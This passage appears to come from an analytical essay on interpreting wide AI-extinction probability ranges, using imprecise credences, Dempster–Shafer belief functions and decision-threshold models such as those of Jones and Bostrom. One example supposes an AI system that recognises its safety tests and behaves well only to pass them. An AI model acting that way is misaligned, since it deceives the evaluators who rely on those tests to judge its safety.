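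Vallinder objects that the evidence gives no reason to set the limit at two tosses. Joyce used a set of probability functions to avoid going beyond the evidence, so the set should contain every function that the evidence allows. Before any evidence comes in, that is nearly all of them. A rule such as "if the chance is known to be 30%, believe it to 30%" doesn't help, because it doesn't determine how likely that chance is. If people have to start with all these functions, inertia affects almost everything they believe, not just their beliefs about unusual coins.

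They can avoid this by choosing a smaller starting set, but Vallinder points out that this choice is partly subjective, as is a precise Bayesian's choice of starting probability. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard also rejects a range of 0% to 100% as the response to having no evidence, because it can block learning and because it conflicts with plausible judgements about which of two events is more likely.

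### How 5% to 95% responds to evidence

A range of 5% to 95% for extinction excludes complete certainty at both ends, so evidence can move it. How it moves is easiest to see in odds, which are 1 to 19 at the low end and 19 to 1 at the high end. Suppose that researchers make a discovery which is ten times as probable if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, and that every committee member agrees on this likelihood ratio of 10. Bayes' rule multiplies everyone's odds by 10:

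Low end: 1/19 × 10 = 10/19, a probability of 10/29, or 34.5%

High end: 19 × 10 = 190, a probability of 190/191, or 99.5%

The range is now 34.5% to 99.5%, so it has moved up and narrowed from 90 percentage points to 65. But the ratio between the odds at its two ends is still 19 ÷ (1/19) = 361, as it was before the discovery, because both odds were multiplied by the same number. In this sense the members disagree as much as they did before.

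| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Range afterwards | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1/171 | 0.03% to 10% | 10 |
| 1/10 | 0.5% to 65.5% | 65 |
| 1 | 5% to 95% | 90 |
| 3 | 13.6% to 98.3% | 85 |
| 10 | 34.5% to 99.5% | 65 |
| 100 | 84.0% to 99.95% | 16 |
| 171 | 90% to 99.97% | 10 |

For the whole range to reach at least 90%, the low end has to rise from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 90% (odds of 9 to 1), which takes a likelihood ratio of 9 × 19 = 171. A person with a precise credence of 50% would need a ratio of only 9. Evidence about AI rarely has a ratio as high as 171, but several weaker findings can together reach it. Three independent findings with ratios of 6 each would be enough, since 6 × 6 × 6 = 216.

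Evidence that has the same weight under every view in the set can narrow the range only by pushing it towards 0% or 100%. Such evidence multiplies the odds at both ends by the same number, so it can't turn 5% to 95%, where those odds differ by a factor of 361, into 40% to 60%, where they differ by a factor of 2.25. If someone's range does shrink towards the middle, something else must have changed it. They may have decided that the extreme views no longer belong in the set, or received evidence that has different weight under the pessimistic and optimistic views.

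Disagreement about the evidence can also widen the range. Suppose a new AI system passes all its safety tests. Some members find this mildly reassuring. Others suspect that the system recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them, so they find the result mildly alarming. If the likelihood ratio could be anything from 1/2 to 2, and both the lowest and highest members might hold either view, the range grows to between 2.6% and 97.4%.

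A speaker who says "5% to 95%" year after year may be responding properly to the evidence. A discovery with a likelihood ratio of 10 and another with a ratio of 1/10 cancel, and the range returns to where it started. The speaker may also have seen little evidence that bears on the question. In either case, the speaker should be able to say which findings moved the ends up and which moved them down, or why none did.

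The reasons behind the two ends may also make it hard to keep the range unchanged when new evidence arrives. Suppose the least worried member reached 5% by giving a 20% chance to superintelligence being built by 2100, and a 25% chance to extinction by then if it is. If somebody builds superintelligence next year, that member should rise to about 25%. The most worried member, at 95%, must already have been nearly certain that it would be built, and so should barely change. A speaker who then still says "5% to 95%" has ignored the evidence, changed the reasons for the low end, or never had a belief that the numbers described.

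One way to test whether evidence can change the range is to ask the speaker in advance what would raise the 5% or lower the 95%. If no conceivable finding would do either, the belief is inert in practice, even though the range stops short of 0% and 100%. The speaker may be politely declining to answer, or may be holding on to the view behind each endpoint whatever the evidence.

### Precise numbers and their critics online

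The same dispute has run for years on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, websites where people debate AI risk. Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defend the orthodox view that being unsure of a probability is no reason to go without one. On this view, people have to act anyway, and their actions make sense only if certain events are likely enough, so someone who declines to give a number still relies on one. Their book's website objects to single p(doom) figures, but not because they are too precise.

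This argument can't rest on a single choice, because one choice doesn't reveal an exact probability. Someone who pays $10 for insurance against a $100 loss may think the loss has a 15% chance of happening, a 60% chance, or any of a set of probabilities above 10%. To infer an exact number, we need many choices and must assume that they fit together as a precise Bayesian's would. Elga tries to show with his bets that rational choices must fit together in this way, so the case for precise numbers depends a good deal on how convincing the replies to him are.

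DiGiovanni (2025), a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues for the other side in *Should you go with your best guess?*, saying that we should sometimes decline to call one outcome more likely than another, less likely or equally likely. The post draws on earlier work with Jesse Clifton and mainly addresses people who want to improve the distant future. If their estimates of an action's overall effect are imprecise enough, they may have no idea whether it does more good than harm.

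In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines asking a friend how likely it is to rain tomorrow. After a moment's thought, the friend says "0.50496847". Most people would find this silly. Clifton concludes that they already accept some imprecision, so we can set aside arguments against imprecision in principle and ask only how imprecise a given belief should be.

That inference is too quick, because an orthodox Bayesian can also laugh at the friend, on the ground that nobody can read their own credence to eight digits. As with Good's black box, there may still be an exact number inside. Rejecting eight digits also does little to justify a range as wide as 5% to 95%. Someone might be unable to choose between 50% and 51% for rain and still be certain that 5% is too low. Following Lewis's advice to state a best guess and its resilience would also avoid the friend's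 mistake, without requiring a set of probabilities.

Critics of imprecision object that the endpoints of a range are as arbitrary as a single number. If the evidence can't justify choosing 37% over 38%, it can hardly justify a range that starts at exactly 5% rather than 4% or 6%. Some defenders, including the philosopher Scott Sturgeon, reply that the boundaries of the range may themselves be vague. That is a fair answer about 4% and 6%, but it doesn't justify leaving out 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate in 2022, which is too far below 5% to be covered by any ordinary vagueness about the boundary.

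Another objection is that people use precise estimates successfully in fields such as medicine and business. Defenders of ranges answer that beliefs in these fields are imprecise too, but the imprecision is usually too small to change the decision. A doctor who thinks a treatment has a 70% to 80% chance of working may have no trouble recommending it. On this account, success in these fields is not evidence that precise numbers would work equally well for the long-term consequences of AI policy.

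The disagreement matters to people choosing which causes to support. DiGiovanni has since argued that, because we can't even imagine many of the consequences of our actions, impartial concern for everyone gives us no reason to prefer one action to another. In July 2026 Vasco Grilo shared Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, on the Effective Altruism Forum and rejected DiGiovanni's argument because it relies on imprecise probabilities. But Elga's concession in 2012 means that his paper can't settle the matter alone. Anyone who rejects imprecise credences because of the two bets also has to explain what is wrong with the rule that lets a person collect the $5.

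## Splitting the range into evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Someone who says "5% to 95%" may be describing their evidence rather than a set of probabilities. They may mean that they have a little evidence that AI will cause extinction, equally little that it won't, and hardly any idea otherwise. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for these amounts separately. The brief applies Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of evidence that Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book.

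### The half-seen die

Lohn asks readers to imagine rolling a six-sided die after seeing only three of its sides. One has a star and two are blank. Three questions about the next roll have different answers:

- How confident can you be that a star will come up? You know of one star on six sides, so the answer is 1/6. This is the Belief in a star.
- How plausible is it that a star could come up? Only two sides are definitely blank, so the answer is 4/6. This is the Plausibility of a star.
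- How probable is a star? If the sides you have seen are a fair guide to the rest, the answer is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three unseen sides. If you looked at those too, Belief, Plausibility and probability would all be equal, although the roll would still be random. Lohn thinks our uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes much more from ignorance than from randomness.

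Ordinary probability divides a total weight of 1 among individual outcomes. Dempster–Shafer theory also allows weight to rest on a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, give the example of a system failure that any of three components could have caused. An expert gives the first component a weight of 0.3 and knows nothing about the other two. An analyst who needs a probability for each might give them 0.35 apiece, but the theory can leave the whole 0.7 on "the second or the third". Belief in a claim is the total weight on outcomes, or groups of outcomes, that guarantee it. Plausibility also counts the weight that merely leaves the claim possible, so

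Plausibility of extinction = 1 − Belief in survival

Evidence for a claim and evidence against it therefore don't have to add up to 100%. In one of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. That gives 80% Belief in Mustard's guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness might still have named the right man.

### Confidence triplets

Lohn writes an expert's assessment as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty in catastrophe (C), certainty in no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, with a star as the catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The probability is

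p = C / (C + N)

If "5% to 95%" means a Belief of 5% and a Plausibility of 95%, then C is 0.05, N is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and the remaining 0.90 is ignorance. For this triplet, the formula gives a probability of 50%.

The triplet [0.5, 0.5, 0] also gives 50%, but it describes someone who thinks they know everything relevant and considers both outcomes equally likely. Lohn suggests that an analyst who considers an expert only partly reliable should scale down the expert's C and N and add the difference to ignorance. If the expert's triplet is [0.5, 0.5, 0] and the analyst considers the expert 10% reliable, the result is the other triplet, [0.05, 0.05, 0.90].

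On this reading, the top of the range is Plausibility, and a speaker can put it at 95% without taking seriously any argument that the risk is 95%. They need only think that the evidence for survival is very weak. Ignorance alone can produce a high Plausibility, so it is not a high estimate of risk. Someone who knows very little about AI should also assign a high Plausibility to AI saving humanity from extinction by some other cause.

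The formula for p causes problems when the two ends of the range are less symmetrical. Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" would become [0.05, 0.5, 0.45], for which Lohn's formula gives 9%. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) uses a standard conversion that shares ignorance equally between the outcomes, which gives 27.5%. Cobb and Shenoy defend a third method, making probabilities proportional to plausibilities, which gives 34%. Lohn's formula also turns [0.15, 0, 0.85] into a probability of 100%, since it ignores the 0.85, and it gives no answer for complete ignorance because it would divide zero by zero.

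### The same Belief behind 0.1% and 25%

Lohn uses triplets to reinterpret the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned experts, whose initial estimates of the risk by 2100 were about 0.1% and 25%. These differ by a factor of 250, but both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe:

| Group | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
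| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

If these triplets were right, the groups would agree about how strong the evidence for catastrophe is, but disagree about how strong the evidence against it is and how much they don't know.

The two groups can have equal Beliefs under a different formula too. If we split ignorance equally between for and against, the triplets in the table give 25% and 50%, which are not the groups' estimates. The triplets [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499] give the correct estimates, and their Beliefs are still equal. But the sceptics' ignorance falls from 50% to 0.1%, which changes the diagnosis. Even if we know an expert's probability and Belief, we can't tell which triplet they have unless we also choose a formula.

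Lohn offers the shared Belief only as a mathematical possibility and doubts that it describes these groups. The concerned experts were impressed by cases in which a more intelligent species had driven a less intelligent one to extinction, which suggests a higher C. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow, which suggests a higher N. The groups may also have treated ignorance differently, because the concerned experts put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Nobody asked the groups the questions that would show whether they differed in these ways.

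### Combining two people

Suppose two people each hold [0.05, 0.05, 0.90] and reached it from separate evidence. Dempster's rule combines them by multiplying each of one person's weights by each of the other's:

- Both support extinction, or one does and the other is ignorant: 0.05 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.0925.
- Both support survival, or one does and the other is ignorant: also 0.0925.
- Both are ignorant: 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81.
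- One supports extinction and the other supports survival: 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005.

The rule discards the 0.005 assigned to conflict and divides the other weights by 0.995 so that they add up to 1. Belief in extinction becomes 9.3% and plausibility 90.7%, so balanced evidence has narrowed the range towards the middle. A set of probabilities from 5% to 95% can't narrow this way when every member gives the evidence the same weight.

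Yager's rule, named after the computer scientist Ron Yager, uses the same products but adds the conflict to ignorance. For two people this makes almost no difference, but it matters a great deal for a crowd. If everyone holds [0.05, 0.05, 0.90], and we combine them all at once, the results are as follows:

| Number of people | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% to 95% | 5% to 95% |
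| 2 | 9.3% to 90.7% | 9.25% to 90.75% |
| 10 | 29% to 71% | 25% to 75% |
| 100 | 49.9% to 50.1% | 0.6% to 99.4% |

Combining evidence from a hundred people puts nearly all the weight on conflict, because somebody's evidence almost always contradicts somebody else's. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and gives a probability of 50% with very little weight on ignorance, while Yager's rule puts nearly all the weight on ignorance.

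Neither rule suits a hundred people who have read the same article. Both multiply the weights as if each person brought new evidence, so they count the article a hundred times. Dempster wrote, in a passage Denœux quotes, that "opinions of different people based on overlapping experiences" don't count as independent sources. Most AI experts know the same arguments, and many know one another's estimates.

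Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have judged the same evidence. This method takes the geometric mean of the experts' figures for each of C, N and I, then rescales the three means to add up to 1. If every expert holds [0.05, 0.05, 0.90], the pooled result is also [0.05, 0.05, 0.90], however many experts there are. Denœux's "cautious rule", designed for overlapping evidence, also leaves identical triplets unchanged. In practice, experts share only some of their evidence, and it is rarely possible to say how much.

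The result also depends on what each expert means by the probability they don't assign to catastrophe. In another of Lohn's examples, one expert is 15% confident of catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. If they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both, and Yager's rule gives a range of 3% to 32%. So a policymaker who has only the 15% and 20% figures can't tell whether the second expert's estimate should make them more or less worried.

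*On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) gives a test for whether two sources should be combined, and the version without ignorance fails it. The test requires that both sources could be describing the same population of cases without contradicting each other about any case. If one expert says catastrophe happens in 15% of cases and the other says 20%, they must contradict each other about at least 5% of the cases. Two people who both hold [0.05, 0.05, 0.90] pass, because their definite judgements could be about the same cases.

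### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in a review of Shafer's book. Sentz and Ferson describe his example, in which one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another doctor gives the same patient a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Combining the two opinions with Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of only 0.01% and assigns the rest to ignorance.

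The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose one expert is 99% sure of extinction, another is 99% sure that people will survive and stay in control, and each gives the remaining 1% to people surviving but losing control. Combining their views with Dempster's rule makes that third outcome certain.

The paradox arises partly because each doctor gave no chance to the other's main diagnosis. That left the tumour as the only diagnosis neither had ruled out, and a Bayesian who took both statements literally could reach the same conclusion. If an analyst instead treats each doctor as 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives the tumour a Belief of about 1% and the other two diagnoses 47% each.

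Specialists disagree about whether this is enough. *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) calls Shafer's 1984 reply to Zadeh convincing. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* says that discounting unreliable sources cannot solve every such problem, and that there is no theoretical way to know in advance whether to trust the rule's result.

With only two outcomes, Dempster's rule can't select an unlikely third one, but it can still hide disagreement. If one expert holds [0.99, 0.01, 0] and another holds [0.01, 0.99, 0], the rule returns [0.5, 0.5, 0], which assigns nothing to ignorance. Yager's rule returns a range of about 1% to 99%. For experts as divided as those who study AI risk, a wide range seems the more honest summary, though a listener couldn't tell from it whether the experts had strong opposing views or no views.

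### Pearl's sandwich

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), the computer scientist Judea Pearl objects to Belief itself, which he interprets as the probability that the evidence proves a claim rather than the probability that the claim is true. An engineer repairing a circuit, for example, usually wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely it is that the evidence proves it.

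Pearl illustrates the difference with a sandwich that is either ham or turkey. Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50%. But he has no evidence about the sandwich, so neither result of the toss would guarantee that he wins, and his Belief in winning is zero. Learning what the sandwich is would raise his Belief to 50%, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who acted on Belief might therefore pay to learn a fact that doesn't change their chance of winning.

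Here a range of 0% to 100% becomes exactly 50% whatever Paul learns. This is almost the reverse of the painted coin case, where a precise credence became a wide range whatever the person learned. Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, prefers belief functions to sets of probabilities as a model of beliefs that respect the evidence, but a set handles this case better because all its members give Paul a 50% chance of winning from the start, though they may assign different probabilities to the sandwich.

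Another of Pearl's objections matters more for AI, because many estimates of AI risk are conditional. Suppose an expert is 90% certain of catastrophe if companies race and 70% certain if they don't. However likely a race is, the overall figure should be between 70% and 90%. But the usual way of encoding if-then rules in Dempster–Shafer theory multiplies the two numbers and gives a Belief of 63%. Pearl thinks this weakness is built into the theory, which has trouble representing conditional knowledge when the probability of the condition is unknown.

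Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that belief functions "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In the next sentence of the abstract, Pearl adds that the available methods for turning this evidence into a coherent state of belief can't use that richness. These objections weaken Belief as a basis for action much more than they weaken Lohn's practical advice. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

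### Reporting three numbers instead of one

Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should be just as sceptical of them. Analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities, so the new figures may be less accurate. But they may be more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert is right, as it can be with witnesses in court. He also admits that having several combination rules with different and sometimes paradoxical results is an important shortcoming. His main aim is clearer communication, so his case doesn't depend on the new figures being more accurate.

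Pearl partly supports that aim. Someone who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure" usually expects listeners to become more confident of the claim, even if they already thought it more than 20% likely. The speaker is reporting support for the claim, which is closer to Belief than to probability. An expert who gives a p(doom) of 20% may be doing the same.

There is less evidence that people can report such support consistently. Curley and Golden (1994), in *Using belief functions to represent degrees of belief*, noted a lack of experiments testing the claims made for belief functions. In a later experiment, reported in *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, Curley treated support as distinct from likelihood and found that people differ in how they assign it. Some would probably need more evidence than others to overcome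 their usual tendency. Legal cases also have definite exhibits and testimony to weigh, whereas an expert on AI extinction must first decide what counts as evidence.

Even rough answers to Lohn's two questions could reveal a misunderstanding. If a speaker who has said "5% to 95%" puts the evidence for extinction at 20% and the evidence against it at 40%, their Belief is 20% and their Plausibility is 60%, so they must have meant something else by the original range.

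## When a wide range settles a decision

Even a very wide range can settle a decision if the same choice is best throughout the range. Rob Wiblin was content with "more than 10% and less than 90%" because no figure in between would much change what he did from day to day.

### The decision threshold

A decision threshold is the probability at which the better choice changes from one option to another. Suppose extinction would be a loss of L, and an action that costs c removes a fraction r of the risk. If the probability of extinction without the action is p, the expected loss is pL without it and (1 − r)pL + c with it. The action is worth its cost if rpL is greater than c, which means

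p > c / (rL)

Suppose L is 1,000 units and r is 0.1, meaning the action removes a tenth of the risk. Then rL is 100 units, so the threshold in percent is the same number as the cost in units.

| Cost of the action | Threshold | Verdict for someone who says "5% to 95%" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Worth it at every probability in the range |
| 50 | 50% | Worth it in the upper half of the range only |
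| 100 | 100% | Not worth it at any probability in the range |

Every probability in the range leads to the same decision about the cheap measure, but the decision about the measure that costs 50 depends on where in the range the risk lies. When the threshold for acting falls inside the range, making a decision requires a further rule, and people disagree about which rule to use.

Whether the range settles a decision depends almost entirely on its low end. A floor of 5% justifies any measure that costs less than 5 units. Measures that cost more than 100 would be a waste even if extinction were certain, so the 95% ceiling further rules out only those that cost between 95 and 100. This is a problem for anyone who states the range, because the evidence supports the ceiling much better than the floor. If the floor falls to 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate in 2022, the range no longer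 settles whether to take even the measure that costs 1.

Whether the range settles the decision also depends on what the speaker meant. If "5% to 95%" is a set of probabilities, the cheap measure is worth taking at every probability in the set. If the two figures are percentiles of a second-order distribution, its mean is at least about 9%, so the range justifies measures costing up to 9 units. If the speaker was politely refusing to answer, the 5% is unsupported and can't justify any measure.

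An analyst can use the formula to work backwards, listing the available decisions and finding the threshold for each before roughly estimating the probability. If every threshold is below 10% or above 90%, and all plausible estimates fall in between, a more exact estimate would be wasted effort. If a threshold is inside the range, the analyst can split the question into parts, as Carlsmith did, and study the parts that could change the decision. But finding the thresholds may be as hard as estimating the probability, because they depend on how bad extinction would be and how much people should give up to avoid it.

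A range may also settle whether to act without settling how much to do. Suppose many measures are available, each costing 1 unit and removing a tenth of the remaining risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would find the first 16 worth their cost, and someone who puts it at 95% would find the first 44 worth it. Everyone in the range agrees on the first 16, but they disagree about the next 28.

### Arguments from a 1% risk

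Several people argue that the threshold for action is so low that nobody needs a good estimate. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose work helped to found modern AI, said in 2025 that catastrophes such as extinction or the destruction of democracy are so bad that even a 1% chance is unacceptable. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports the remark and his call for independent checks on AI companies' safety methods. If a 1% risk is enough to justify those checks, any estimate between 5% and 95% justifies them too.

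Taken literally, though, Bengio's claim is about a risk, and the formula gives thresholds only for actions. In the example above, a 1% risk would justify spending up to 1 unit to remove a tenth of it, but not spending 50 units, so whether a risk is acceptable depends on what people would have to give up to reduce it.

The blog post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues more cautiously that urgent research and precautions are warranted if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology we can't be confident humanity would survive. The 1% is the chance of building such technology, not of extinction. If the technology had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the overall risk would be 0.1%, far below the low end of "5% to 95%". The post doesn't specify which precautions to take, so it supports doing something but leaves open how much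 to give up for it.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes a similar argument in terms of lives in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Just after receiving a Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman had announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety, and he then founded an institute for mathematicians who want to do the same. Gowers joined its advisory panel even though he did not know how worried he ought to be. He wrote that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, which is surely worth the effort.

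Gowers's figure is 0.001 multiplied by the world's population, so the 0.1% is a fall of a tenth of a percentage point, for example from 5% to 4.9%. That fall is the product of p and r, and anyone who can estimate the product directly doesn't need a value for p. But to achieve it, mathematicians would have to remove 2% of the danger if the risk is 5%, and only about 0.1% if the risk is 95%. If "0.1%" meant a thousandth of the existing risk, the expected number of lives saved would be about 400,000 at a risk of 5% and nearly eight million at 95%.

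The sums are so large that very small reductions in risk seem to justify projects. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, with $30 million to build AI that does not act on its own and can help keep other systems safe. If we value each life at $10 million, LawZero has to save three lives on average to justify that funding, which requires lowering the probability of extinction by about 1 in 2.7 billion. But nobody could show whether a given project lowers the probability by that much, has no effect, or raises it slightly.

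### The difference an action makes

The threshold depends on r, the share of the risk that an action removes, as much as on the cost, and a range for p usually contains no information about r. With a loss of 1,000 and a cost of 1, the threshold is 1% if the action removes a tenth of the risk, but 10%, which is inside the range, if it removes a hundredth. If it removes less than a thousandth, the action isn't worth its cost even if extinction is certain. A measure that increases the risk, perhaps by driving research into secret projects, isn't worth adopting even if it is free.

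So people can agree that the risk is at least 1% and still reject a proposed precaution. One critic of the argument from a 1% risk objected that most safety research at the time had no measurable effect, because nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet. This objection has become weaker as AI systems have grown more capable, but it is the right kind of objection because it concerns whether the precaution works, which can't be determined from any estimate of the risk.

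Multiplying an average p by an average r can also give a badly wrong answer, because the two may be related. Suppose person A gives equal credence to a 5% risk if alignment is easy and a 95% risk if it is hard. A research programme would remove 19% of the risk if alignment is easy but only 1% if it is hard. The average risk is 50% and the average reduction is 10%, which would make the programme worth 50 units. But it is worth 9.5 units if alignment is easy (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.19) and 9.5 if alignment is hard (1,000 × 0.95 × 0.01). A should spend up to 9.5 units on it in either case, so the width of the range makes no difference here.

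People with very high estimates often reach them because they think little can be done, at least by technical means. So a higher p(doom) isn't always a reason to spend more on a particular measure.

The range does give information about r when the speaker means 5% if governments halt development and 95% if companies race. A halt would then remove 90 of the 95 percentage points of risk, and with a loss of 1,000 units it would be worth up to 900 units. A listener who took the range as the speaker's uncertainty about a fixed risk would learn nothing about r from it.

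### Jones on how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates the best amount to spend from assumptions about the size of the risk and how much spending reduces it. US agencies that write safety rules value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual US output per person of about $85,000. If the danger comes once in the next ten to twenty years, spending 5% to 10% of income every year could be appropriate, before adjusting for how well the spending works.

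Jones's full model makes that adjustment. Its main version assumes the following:

- The risk of extinction is 1%, and it comes once, after ten years.
- No amount of money can remove half of this risk.
- Spending one year's entire gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the rest.
- People care only about their own lives and consumption, and place no value on future generations.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending is 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. If people also give future generations as much weight as one population the size of the present one, the best level for an initial risk of 1% rises to 29.5%.

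These risks are all below 5%, but the same equation can be applied to higher ones. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the best level of spending is 33% of GDP at a risk of 5% and 60% at 95%. Spending less than doubles while the risk rises nineteenfold, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before and leaves people with less to live on. Spending anything at all is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.24%. Someone who accepts the model and a range of 5% to 95% can therefore conclude that society should spend an enormous amount, but not whether that is a third of output or well over half.

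But the result depends heavily on how effective the spending is. If a year's GDP would remove only 1% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the threshold would rise from 0.24% to about 16%, which is inside the range. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should then spend nothing, while someone who puts it at 95% should still spend 57% of GDP.

Jones allows for such doubts by running the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random. The risk ranges from 0% to 2%, the share of it that can be removed ranges from none to all, and the share of that removable risk that a year's GDP would remove ranges from none to 99%. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the runs, mostly those where the risk is low and the money has little effect. When the risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%, and the best level is zero in about an eighth of the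 runs.

The random draws show which assumptions matter, but they are not evidence about how effective spending would be. Nobody has measured what a year of national output would achieve if spent on AI safety, and Jones leaves open which policies the money should pay for. He compares the problem with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, but he admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. His argument is most convincing for modest increases in spending on projects with some evidence behind them, and much less so for spending 15.8% of GDP, because it is unclear whether there are enough useful projects to fund.

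### Bostrom on when to launch

Jones takes it for granted that somebody will develop advanced AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people should launch it, and his thresholds are far higher than Bengio's 1%. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. If a launch goes well, he assumes, new medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching at once then increases life expectancy if

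(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

and this is true whenever p is below about 97%. Someone who says "5% to 95%" should therefore be in favour of launching, at every probability in the range.

Bostrom's conclusion seems opposite to Bengio's, but the two could agree about the probability. Bengio describes extinction as a loss to avoid, while Bostrom compares it with the alternative, in which everyone now alive dies of something else, most within decades. He likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

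The 97% threshold depends on the assumption that life expectancy after a successful launch would be 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, the threshold would be 33%, which is inside the range. For the whole range to favour launching, life expectancy after a successful launch must be more than 800 years, since a 5% chance of 800 years is worth the same as a certain 40. A person can be sure of their range for extinction risk and still be unable to decide, because they don't know how much superintelligent medicine could extend life.

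If people can wait while researchers make the technology safer, they also have the option of launching later, rather than now or never. But people will go on dying of ordinary causes during the delay. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the delay that maximises life expectancy for different initial risks and rates of progress. In the following figures, a year of life in the distant future counts the same as a year of life now.

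| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best delay if the risk is 5% | If it is 50% | If it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

If safety work achieves nothing, there is no reason to wait at any risk in the range. If it removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, everyone in the range should wait between eight months and two years, a fairly small disagreement. The range matters most when progress is slower. At 10% a year, the person at 5% launches immediately, while the person at 95% waits more than fifteen years. As in Jones's model, the effect of the range depends on how much people can change the risk.

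The answers also change if people care less about the distant future. When Bostrom reduces the value of future years by 3% a year and assumes no safety progress, it is best to launch immediately if the risk is 5% and never to launch if it is 50% or above.

Leaving out future generations makes the loss from extinction much smaller than many people think it is. Bostrom leaves the perspective that includes them for later work, but notes that it can favour very long delays if they make extinction less likely. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as well as years of good life for themselves. The reply was that concern for children does favour waiting, but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying. That is a fair answer about families, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue. Someone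 who gives that wish much weight could have a threshold far below 97%.

### What it is worth to find out

When the threshold is inside the range, the spread of a person's credence starts to matter. The value of information is how much better a person's decision will be, on average, if they learn a given fact first.

The action that costs 50 units removes a tenth of the risk. It saves 50 units on average for both person A, who is torn between 5% and 95%, and person B, who is sure of 50%. The saving equals the cost, so neither has a reason to prefer acting or not acting.

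Suppose A can find out the true risk before choosing. If it is 95%, A acts, using 50 units to save 95, a gain of 45. If it is 5%, A does nothing and gains nothing. The average gain is 22.5 units, so finding out is worth up to that much to A. The same research is worth nothing to B, who has nothing to learn about the risk.

| Cost of the action | Value to A (half on 5%, half on 95%) | Value if credence is even from 5% to 95% | Value to B (all on 50%) |
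|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.25 | 0 |
| 80 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

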